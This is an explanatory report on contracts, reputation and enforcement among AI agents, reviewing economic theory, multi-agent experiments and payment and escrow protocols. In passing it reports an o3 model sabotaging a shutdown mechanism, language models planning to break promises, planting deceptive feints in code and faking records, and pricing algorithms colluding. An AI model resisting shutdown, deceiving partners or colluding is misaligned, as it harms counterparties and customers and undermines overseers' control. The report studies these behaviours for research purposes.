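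Ownership by the chef would work just as well if only the chef could invest. But if the skipper can also spend 100 to plan a better itinerary that adds another 240, the chef should not be the owner, because the skipper would have to share the gain with two people and so wouldn't invest. If the tycoon is the owner, both chef and skipper invest. The tycoon is the best owner in this case, despite investing nothing, because neither of the others can do without the tycoon. Hart and Moore also conclude that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, since two owners could each hold up everyone else. A specialised model and the only dataset it can work with would be an example.

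The theory applies to the agents themselves as well as to the things they trade. Suppose a retailer spends months adapting its business to one AI model. The model's creator decides whether to alter the model, raise its price or retire it, unless its contract with the retailer covers those decisions. A retailer that worries about this will invest less in adapting to the model than would be best for the retailer and the creator together.

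*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) considers whether AI agents might write contracts with fewer gaps, using a model by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that separates the cost of drafting a contract from the later cost of proving a breach. In the model, even tiny drafting costs make vague contracts the best choice. A contract that grades performance on ten levels has to distinguish 45 pairs of levels, and an eleventh level adds ten more distinctions while improving decisions only in a narrow band of cases. Costs of proof don't have this effect, because the parties pay to verify only what happened.

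Under the model, contracts should become more precise because language models can draft clauses at almost no cost. Rinehart doubts this, partly because there may be too many contingencies for even a computer to list, and partly because courts may not accept an agent's data logs or its explanations of itself as evidence. The evidence problem matters more for credibility, because even a precise clause gives nobody a reason to keep it if nobody can show that it was broken.

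### Gaps in an agent's instructions

Hadfield and Koh take their comparison between incomplete contracts and incompletely specified AI rewards from earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models and gives two reasons why a designer's reward always leaves gaps. Real situations are too numerous and complicated to list, and human values are hard to express as a numerical reward even for situations the designer foresees.

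Contracts between people have the same gaps, yet they mostly work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that they work because law and culture supply the missing terms. A person who promises 10,000 labelled images knows without being told that random labels won't do, and a judge would agree. An agent rewarded for delivering the images has this background only if its training supplied it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on agents that fill gaps the way people do, using the norms around an agreement as well as its words.

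A deal between two agents can leave gaps in both the contract and the agents' instructions. For example, the contract may not specify whether the buyer is allowed to resell the data, and the buyer may not have told its agent whether it wants to. Residual control fills the gap in the contract. The nearest equivalent for the agent is its creator's power to retrain it or switch it off, which works only if the agent doesn't resist. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut it down.

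### Repeat business and reputation

People kept promises long before there were reliable courts, often because they expected to meet again. Suppose the seller will make datasets for the same buyer as long as the buyer pays 65. If the buyer pays only 40 once, it gains 25 but loses the 15 it would have made on every later deal. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another deal after each one is at least 62.5%.

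Repetition stops deterring cheating if both sides know which deal is the last, because the buyer will cheat on that deal. The seller then won't make the last dataset, so the buyer has nothing to lose by cheating on the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Tewolde and colleagues therefore use a weighted coin flip to decide when a repeated game ends. The buyer may also cheat on an unusually large deal. If one dataset is ten times the usual size, the buyer gains 250 by cheating on it, and the chance of another ordinary deal would have to be above 94% to prevent that. Repetition deters cheating even less when partners keep changing, as Tewolde and colleagues confirmed with language models.

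Reputation can work even when partners change, because the next seller can punish a buyer for cheating the last one. Tewolde and colleagues explain that players must see enough of one another's past and be likely to play again, though not necessarily with the same partner. Sellers must also be willing to refuse a known cheat, which means giving up money today for everyone else's benefit. If a record lists only refusals, it doesn't show whether a seller was punishing a cheat or was simply unreliable. Recording whom each seller refused helps in theory, though people seem to judge by simpler rules.

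This system is harder to maintain with AI agents than with people. Wyse and colleagues point out that anyone can start and end agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to lose. If sellers trust newcomers, a buyer's agent can pay 40, drop its name and return under another. To deter this, a new identity would have to cost more than the 25 the agent gained. Otherwise the record has to be traceable to the agent's principal or creator, as a registry entry is.

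Agents may also erase or fake their records. Hadfield and Koh report a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down among players who stay in the market for a very long time, but it can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time. Perfect records, however, could bar an agent permanently for one accidental breach, and they could send all the business to a few agents with long, favourable histories. Hadfield and Koh therefore suggest that erasing some old entries might help, which is different from letting agents choose which entries to erase.

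Firms also rely on relational contracts, informal understandings that no court would enforce but that both sides keep because they value the relationship. These contracts are flexible. If the dataset turns out to need a new category halfway through, a seller who expects more business adds it, and the buyer pays a bit extra without consulting a lawyer. Hadfield and Koh raise two doubts about whether AI agents could do the same. The agents need a shared sense of what is reasonable when nobody has specified it, and they need a way to pass value back and forth. An agent whose training rewards only the number of customers it serves has no use for a bonus. An unwritten understanding also may not survive the replacement of a model if the new agent knows nothing about it.

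### Agents that read each other's code

Software can in principle show the other side exactly how it makes decisions, which people can't do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each program can read the other's text. Both programmers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so they cooperate, and each programmer gets a payoff of 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1, so both have a reason to cooperate even without repeated play or a reputation to protect.

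Tennenholtz extends the result to other games. Programs that read each other's code can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as possible. Some of these outcomes are very lopsided, so the ability to read code makes good agreements possible but does not guarantee them.

The matching trick is fragile because adding a line to one program makes the two texts differ, even if the line doesn't change what the program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this problem with programs that look for a mathematical proof about what the other will do. These programs cooperate with programs that have different code, but never with one that defects. However, Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that this works only for programs in a small,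 purpose-built logical language. In a 2013 tournament where entrants could submit any program and read the others, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

If two programs each simulate the other before deciding what to do, they get stuck in a loop. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but occasionally cooperates without simulating, so that the chain of simulations ends.

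Glass suggests having a language model read a plain-language description of each side's strategy. Rewording then matters much less, but the model can make mistakes. With the payoffs Glass uses, a strategy loses about five times as much when someone wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with someone else. An older problem is that if both strategies are to share exactly when the other would, both sharing and both refusing fit the descriptions equally well, so something else has to settle which happens. Whoever writes a description may also try to deceive the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models told to use deception put feints in their code.

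All these schemes need some assurance that the program shown is the one that will act. Tennenholtz provides it by having a shared computer run both programs. For two companies' shopping agents, someone would have to run that computer, and each agent's behaviour depends on model weights and private instructions that its creator and principal may not want to reveal. Even then, a program's decision to deliver the dataset doesn't ensure that the buyer receives it. Reading code therefore shifts enforcement from the promise to the machine, which may be easier to check, but the agents still need a trusted third party.

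### Cartels

Enforceable contracts can also harm people outside them. The same payoff table describes two sellers in a price-fixing pact, where delivering means keeping prices high and withholding means undercutting. Without enforcement, each seller undercuts and earns 1. A binding payment of 1.5 from any seller who undercuts keeps both prices high and earns each seller 2, at the expense of customers who are not party to the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem about the highest total payoff counts only the players in the game, so it does not account for the customers' losses.

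Courts won't enforce such a contract. Price-fixing agreements are void under European Union law and a crime in the United States, so a seller who gets undercut can't sue for the payment of 1.5. A cartel therefore loses its best tool, but it can still rely on repeated dealing, which with these payoffs can keep prices high whenever the chance of meeting again is at least one half. For shops that reset their prices every day, the chance is far higher than that. A cartel might also use software that makes the payment automatically, without a court.

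Pricing algorithms may not need an agreement to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh review laboratory studies in which algorithms that repeatedly set prices independently of one another learned to keep them above the competitive level. They also cite evidence of the same effect among German petrol stations. A creator could also sell rival firms agents that happen to be good at keeping prices high together, which Hadfield and Koh call backdoor collusion.

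Refusing to enforce contracts does nothing about any of this, so regulators would have to act on the algorithms. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes work that attributes the high prices to algorithms that stop exploring alternatives too early. In that work, forcing them to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. If that explanation is right, a rule about how firms train pricing agents could help. But an agent that understands why high prices are profitable would presumably not need to find them by trial and error, so such a rule would restrain it less.

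### The contest to build the toughest negotiator

Two principals can also harm each other. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a principal can benefit from sending a negotiator with different incentives from their own, and that the best choice is often someone less eager to reach agreement. There are limits to how stubborn a human negotiator a principal can find, but they may be able to give an AI agent almost any preferences.

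Suppose the buyer and seller negotiate over the dataset before the seller starts work, with a total gain of 30 to divide. Ordinary agents agree on 65. If the buyer's agent will walk away from any price above 60, an ordinary seller's agent accepts 60, since a gain of 10 is better than nothing. The seller can likewise push the price up to 70 by using an agent that refuses anything lower. If both principals choose tough agents, no price is acceptable to both, and the dataset never gets made.

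A principal who picks a tough agent gains 5 if the other side's agent is ordinary and loses 10 if it is also tough. If the principals choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other, in equilibrium each picks the tough agent a third of the time, and one deal in nine fails. If tough agents insist on 25 of the 30 instead of 20, each principal picks one two-thirds of the time, and four deals in nine fail. Hadfield and Koh fear a "race to the bottom" of this kind.

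Making an agent tough works only if the other side can see that it is tough and believes it will stay so. That is hard to believe of an agent whose principal can rewrite its instructions in a minute. Unfortunately, an enforceable contract can make the toughness credible. Following the economists Jackson and Wilkie, Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a game of chicken in which each player swerves or goes straight. The best total is 3, when player 1 swerves and gains 1 while player 2 goes straight and gains 2. But player 1 can sign a binding promise to pay player 2 an extra 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 will then go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2, player 2 gets nothing, and the 20 is never paid.

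The contract in the computing swap needed both signatures, whereas player 1 makes this promise alone. Geffner and colleagues propose a procedure that restores some of the protection. Players make binding promises in small, capped steps and continue to the next step only if everyone agrees. In one example, a joint project would bring one player 10 and cost the other 3. The player who gains promises the other 1 in each of six rounds, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3. If either departs from the plan, they stop making promises and the project doesn't happen. Because each step is small, no single promise can change the game enough to make departing worthwhile. Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for nearly all games, though it doesn't guarantee that players will settle on the same bargain. They suggest a default for that, such as dividing the gain equally, which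 would mean a price of 65 for the dataset.

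## What experiments with contracting agents have found

In theory, selfish agents are better off if they can sign contracts that penalize breaking a promise. Experiments can test whether agents actually come up with such contracts, accept them and play well under them. The earliest experiments used reinforcement learners, programs that start out knowing nothing about a game and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

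### Learning to contract by trial and error

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let learning agents offer one another binding transfers of reward. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect if the others accept it. The software then moves reward between the agents whenever one of them does what the contract describes.

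In all the games, what is best for each player is bad for the group. Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and the other three unfold over many steps. In one, cars near a merge can let an ambulance through but lose some time by doing so. In another, apples grow only if someone stops picking them to clean a polluted river. In the third, apples regrow slowly wherever players have picked almost all of them. The researchers fixed the form of each contract and left the agents to settle a number in it, such as how much the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it clears.

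Learning agents have trouble discovering that a contract is useful. An agent that has never cleaned the river earns nothing from a contract that pays for cleaning, so it learns to reject the contract and never finds out what it could have earned. The training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), avoids this problem by teaching agents in two stages. They first play under contracts that the software picks at random, until they know how to act under each. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way earned more in total with contracts than without them.

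Haupt and colleagues also prove that a wider range of possible contracts leads to a higher total reward, even if each agent sees only part of the game. In practice, a wider range also gives the agents more to learn, so the designer has to balance the two. No agent could break a contract in these experiments, so they compare perfect enforcement with no contract.

### Contracts in Minecraft

Language models can write their own contract terms instead of just agreeing on a single number. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) let two language-model agents do this in the video game Minecraft. They added a stage for negotiating a contract and another for judging it to Voyager, an existing agent that plays the game.

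In one of the two test worlds, the players mine iron and diamonds, which are worth different amounts to each player. A player called Gizmo gets 4 emeralds for each piece of iron, and one called Glitch gets 5 for each diamond. In the published negotiation, Gizmo offered to mine all 12 pieces of iron, leave all 6 diamonds to Glitch, and pay Glitch 10 emeralds at the end. Glitch asked for 14 and said this would leave them equal, but it had not subtracted the payment from Gizmo's total. Gizmo noticed that the split would be 34 to 44 and offered 9, which would have given each player 39. They settled on 11 because Glitch argued that diamonds take more effort to mine.

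The payment affected only how the players shared the 78 emeralds. The total rose because they agreed who would mine what. Without a contract, each player mined whatever suited it, and the total was lower. In the other world, giant mushrooms regrow only while a nearby river has little slime in it. Contracts again raised the total, and one that gave each player a permanent job did better than one that had them swap jobs regularly. Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

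### A board game in which promises can fail

Wyse and colleagues ran a much larger test, CT-Bench, based on an older research game called Colored Trails. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. Those two corners are green, and half of the other squares are red and half blue. To move onto a square, a player must give up one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green.

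A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every remaining chip. A player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six steps. If both players take it and each pays for six steps, they finish with 70 points each. Their total of 140 is the highest possible, and the normalised joint reward is the pair's actual total divided by 140.

On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish with their own chips. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue can't.

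In the main version of the game, the players cannot swap chips directly. Instead, a player promises to use its own chips to cover a certain number of the other's steps, and can refuse when the time comes. Suppose each player needs two chips from the other and Red is due to receive first. If Blue covers Red's two steps and Red then refuses to cover Blue's, Red finishes with 80 points instead of 70, and Blue finishes with 0 instead of 70.

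Six models each played against a copy of themselves, with instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. The table shows how often each model broke its promises without a contract, and its joint reward with and without a program-enforced contract.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
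| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Broken promises explain only part of the difference in scores between models. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises but still scored higher than GPT-4.1, which kept most of its own. Some pairs presumably scored badly because they never made the deals they needed.

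### Terms in code, in words and in points

The coded contract raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89, about 17 points a game. Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to agree on who would supply chips for which squares. A separate judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turned their agreement into a list of squares, and both players had to confirm it. When a player stepped onto a listed square, the program took the chip from the player who had promised it. If that player had run out of that colour, their score dropped to zero.

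Nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Two of the other three models were already close to the maximum, and the third, Llama Scout, did no better with a contract.

In a second version, the judge used no list but reread the whole negotiation at every move and had the chip transferred if it decided that the agreement covered that move. Under the third kind of contract, promises about chips were unenforceable, but each player could commit to giving the other up to 20 of its points on reaching the goal.

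On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Wrongly approved moves do not explain the lower rate with natural-language contracts, because only 3 of the 1,155 moves the judge approved fell outside the agreement. This check would not catch moves that the judge wrongly refused. The terms of the natural-language contracts were also not much worse than those of the coded ones. Under both kinds, the players agreed on about 1.3 squares each, but each needed 2, so they still had to make further promises during the game.

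With a coded contract, models proposed 3.0 extra arrangements per game and accepted 1.4. With a natural-language contract, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. Models that turned down an extra deal cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time under the natural-language version and 74% under the coded one. They seem to have assumed that a conversation ending in agreement had settled everything, whereas the coded contract's list of squares may make it easier to notice that one is missing.

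The points contract raised the average only slightly, to 0.78. It pays a player only if the partner finishes, which gives the player a reason to help. But each chip costs 5 points, so a payment of 10 points only just covers the two chips that a partner needs. The contract did help a little at the end of the board. Players who controlled the last squares before the goal and no longer needed anything from their partner broke 21% of their promises there, down from 30%.

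Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swap red and blue chips simultaneously, so there is no promise to break. In that version, the coded contract raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. This is good evidence that most of the 0.12 gain in the main version came from making promises binding, and less from having the players plan together.

### Who gains from the contract

On the boards where only Blue needed help, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. Red has little reason to sign unless the terms favour it, because it loses 5 points for every chip it gives Blue. In 49% of these contracts, though, each side supplied chips for the same number of squares. To come out ahead, Red would have to plan a new route across blue squares using chips that Blue supplies, and the models may not have found such routes. Both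 players beat what they could have scored without dealing with each other in 6% of these games with a contract and in none without one.

Points are easier to bargain over than routes, and the points contracts were more lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player promised the other any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding 20 points for its help and offering none, and Blue agreed to give 18. When Red issued ultimatums on the unequal boards, it got an average of 7.4 more points than it promised.

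Knowing the other player's position helped too. GPT-4.1 playing Red gained a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's chips and best route, and 5.1 when neither player could see the other's. Blue was just as dependent on Red in both cases, but Red could take advantage of that dependence only when it knew about it.

### Pairing models that keep promises with models that don't

A smaller set of 320 games paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each side needs the other. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 promises that GPT-4.1 called on it to keep, and GPT-4.1 kept about three-quarters of its own. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept only 6 promises and broke 96, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43.

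| Pair | Points in total, no contract | Points in total, coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 first, Qwen-3-30B second | 8 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-30B first, GPT-4.1 second | 55 | 114 |
| GPT-4.1 first, Claude Haiku 4.5 second | 130 | 120 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 first, GPT-4.1 second | 134 | 120 |

In the second row, nearly all of the 55 points went to Qwen-3-30B, which let GPT-4.1 pay for its steps and then stopped cooperating. With the coded contract, both players usually reached the goal. But the contract slightly lowered the total for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done well on promises alone. Perhaps they relied on contracts that left out a square they needed, whereas without a contract they would have made a new promise and kept it. If the pattern holds more widely, enforcement helps most between strangers with no reason to trust each other, and it could slightly hurt partners who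 already do.

These results warrant some caution. All six models date from 2025, and each played only against itself except in the mixed pairs. Most models played each board once, although running each board five times with GPT-4.1 did not change the ranking of the contracts. Every game was a one-off, so players had no reputation to protect. Nothing unexpected could happen on the board, which favors a contract that lists squares in advance.

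Enforcement was also free and almost perfect. The joint reward counts only what the players ended up with, so CT-Bench doesn't measure transaction costs. Its closest measure is the number of separate promises to pay for steps, which was 38% lower among players with a coded contract, much as an employment contract saves a firm from bargaining over every task. But those players also had to negotiate the contract, and a judge had to write it down. If the pair had been charged more than about 17 points a game for this, they would have done better without the contract.

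### Contracts against reputation, repetition and mediation

Contracts are one of several ways to get selfish agents to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared them with three alternatives, using six models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in every possible pairing, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the computing swap. Another was the trust game, in which the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns.

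Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw what the new partner had done in its last three rounds. One version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. Under mediation, players could delegate their decision to a program whose full plan they knew in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the program might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who delegates never cooperates alone.

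For contracts and mediators, each model drafted a proposal, the players voted on the drafts, and each player then decided whether to accept the winning draft. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
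|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best at first, but their lead over mediation came largely from GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, which often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest. The lead disappeared once users had dropped the weaker models. Repeated interaction also nearly caught up with contracts, and it needs no enforcer. For capable agents that expect to meet often, a contract might therefore add little, and the burden of using one could outweigh the benefit.

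An accurate record of past dealings helped the models surprisingly little by itself. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They also did worse when they had more information about past dealings, perhaps because they handle long histories poorly. Reputation might still work among agents if a platform summarised the record instead of listing it.

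Scores with contracts varied widely between models. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning scored 1.14. A score above 1 is possible because contracts let a model collect payments from others on top of the gains from cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". One well-drafted contract was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. In the three-player public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. Drafting was harder in the trust game, where Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

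The program carried out every contract and every mediator's plan exactly. The experiment compares kinds of arrangement, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage of contracts would remain if enforcement depended on a court that was slow or sometimes wrong.

### When nobody carries out the contract

Ordinary commercial contracts aren't carried out automatically, so a supplier who finds it cheaper to deliver late can usually do so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, a test based on such a contract. A customer and a catering supplier negotiate terms in ordinary language, then take turns paying and producing over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and some deliveries go missing. Either side can ignore the contract at any step.

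The researchers judge each contract by translating it into a formal condition on what happens during the game. A pair of strategies complies if it meets the condition with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. A contract's value to each side is what that side could expect to earn if each complied for as long as the other did. The researchers can therefore distinguish a bad contract from a good one that somebody broke.

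The models in ContractSim had trouble with both stages. When little was uncertain, they agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. In one of the highly uncertain settings, only 3 of 9 model pairings did, and a simple rule-based negotiator outperformed the models. Clauses covering lost deliveries or price rises could have improved these contracts, but the models didn't add them unless the prompt told them to, even though another clause would have cost almost nothing to write. Low drafting costs therefore don't automatically lead to more complete contracts.

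Once a contract was in force, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes to earn more from partners who were cooperating. Making the contract easier to fulfil didn't stop them. When the prompt either told them not to defect or described institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Their earnings also fell significantly, though part of the loss was presumably money they would otherwise have taken from their partners.

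This is evidence that the models respond to a reason to comply, even if no program forces them to. But an instruction from the agent's own principal gives the other side little protection, because a caterer cannot check what the customer told its agent, and the customer earns more by leaving the instruction out.

### Promises without a contract

Agents sometimes plan to break their word before they give it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. The models wrote down a private plan, then announced an action to the group, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had already planned to break, rather than cases where it lost track of its word or changed its mind. Penalties are more likely to deter planned breaches than mistakes, because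 an agent that plans a breach can take the penalty into account.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies games played only once. Because the payoffs are fully known, its method can list every combination of announcements and identify each case where a player would gain by breaking one. It concludes that frontier models readily break public promises when this serves their interests. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games, and the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

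Shi and colleagues also found that some models treat an announcement as a commitment, while others treat it as cheap talk, a message that binds nobody. When the two kinds were paired, the resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An explicit contract could help even before anyone enforces it, because it shows which statements both sides intend as binding.

Enforcement is less effective against promises that an agent was never able to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether language-model agents know the limits that their setup places on what they can do. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions might promise to check on a delivery next week. If it doesn't know that it will forget, the threat of a penalty won't stop it from making the promise. CT-Bench sets a player's score to zero for promising a chip it doesn't have, but this deters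 players only because they can count their chips.

### Markets run by laboratories

Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that there were few tests of how AI agents behave in groups. Laboratories have since built whole markets for these agents, but the markets have provided more evidence about search and bargaining than about enforcement.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An agent can only search, send a message, propose an order, pay, or fetch new messages. A customer's agent might look for restaurants that serve empanadas and have free parking, ask several about their menus, and place an order.

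The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. The models could have compared quotes with little effort, yet they tended to take the first one, which is a problem for the prediction that agents will make search easier by comparing many quotes. Sellers in such a market would have good reason to spend money on speed rather than on better food.

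In Magentic Marketplace, a central system handles payments, and customers cannot complain or get their money back. Bansal and colleagues mention refunds and reviews as features that researchers could add. Adding them would make the market convenient for testing enforcement, because the same agents could trade with and without a right to a refund.

Anthropic didn't vary enforcement in Project Deal either. It ran the market four times and honoured the deals from only one run, but nobody knew which one until the end. The runs differed in the models the agents used. People whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals than those whose agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus.

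In Project Deal, instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and after adjusting for this Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less. Tough bargaining did help in CT-Bench, where Blue needed Red's chips and had nobody else to ask. Project Deal had 69 people trading and over 500 items on offer, so an agent that disliked an offer could often look elsewhere.

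## Enforcement by software, platforms and arbitrators

In most of the experiments with contracting agents, a program carried out every agreement exactly and at no charge. Real purchases have several stages, and software can enforce some of them far better than others.

In the earlier example of the made-to-order dataset, a retailer's agent might order 10,000 labelled product photographs from a data company's agent for $6,500. The photographs would cost the data company $5,000 to produce and be worth $8,000 to the retailer and nothing to anyone else.

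### Terms that neither side can rewrite

Before any money moves, the agents need a record of what they agreed. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which settles disputes outside the courts, launched a standard for such records on 24 June 2026. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works. Software computes a fingerprint from the seller's terms, a short string that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The retailer's agent fetches the terms, checks them against the fingerprint quoted for the deal, and pays. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. If they later disagree about whether the seller promised 95% accuracy, anyone can recompute the fingerprint from each copy and see which one matches the payment record.

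The record shows which words applied, but the parties can still disagree about what they mean. They might dispute, for example, whether a photograph of a navy jacket is accurately labelled "black". The protocol also doesn't withhold payments. The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and presents it as a source of evidence for courts and arbitrators.

The AAA runs the protocol with Integra Ledger, a company that builds legal infrastructure for agents. Founding contributors include Google, IBM, Wayfair, the payments company Circle and several blockchain networks. Any organisation with a web server can adopt the protocol, according to the press release that Cejvan (2026) reproduces in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. No one appears to have used it in a dispute yet. A pre-launch draft on the Legal Context Protocol website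 describes an apparently invented dispute over medical equipment.

### Proof that the agent may buy

The seller's agent also needs proof that someone has authorised the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed statements called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that both mandates carry a fingerprint of the same checkout, so nobody can use permission to pay for the photographs on a different order. The retailer's agent passes the payment mandate to the company that supplies its payment credentials, which verifies the mandate and issues a token for the purchase. AP2 relies on other protocols for messages between agents and for access to tools, so flaws in those protocols can also affect payments.

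Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* describes an earlier version of the standard, in which a user could sign limits in advance, such as a spending cap, permitted types of merchant and a period of validity. Software can then reject a $7,500 order when the cap is $7,000, without anyone at the retailer watching. It can't detect that the retailer's agent misunderstood a request for photographs of shoes, because every signature would still be valid. The AP2 specification therefore offers the signed mandates as evidence to help payment networks work out who is liable.

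These standards are still in development. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. A group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is still developing common specifications from them, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for comment. Its proposed Intent Services would let payment companies look up what a consumer authorised before, during and after a purchase, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are developing a shared way to recognise trusted agents, though each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times'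 *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). As with the Legal Context Protocol, there seems to be no published case in which one of these records settled a dispute.

### Escrow and who can release it

Whichever side pays or delivers first has to trust the other, unless a third party holds the buyer's money in escrow until the seller delivers. The third party can be a bank, a marketplace or a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They all run the program and have to agree on the result, so the buyer can't take back its deposit unless the program's rules allow it.

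Escrow ensures that the money is there, but how much the seller gets depends on who can release it. If the retailer alone decides, and gets a refund when it rejects the work, it can threaten to reject good photographs, so the hold-up problem returns. A seller that expects to bargain to an even split of the $8,000 would get only $4,000, so it never starts the work.

If the money instead stays locked until both sides sign, the seller has the stronger threat, because without its signature the retailer loses both its deposit and the photographs. The two sides together have $14,500 at stake, and an even split gives the seller $7,250, which is $750 more than the deposit. The seller can count on exactly the $6,500 deposit only if someone neutral releases the money for work that meets the terms.

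Software is good at enforcing deadlines. A smart contract might pay the seller unless the retailer objects within seven days. This protects the seller if the retailer never replies, but the retailer has to spot bad work within those seven days. Tying up $6,500 in escrow for a month costs about $27 at 5% interest, which is little for a purchase of this size. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* recommends escrow for high-value commitments. For frequent small purchases, where a dispute would cost more than the deal, it recommends checking delivery before or around the time of payment.

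### Limits on the agent doing the work

The seller's agent now has to get the photographs labelled, and it could easily spend more on this than the job is worth. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two research agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000 because nobody noticed for eleven days.

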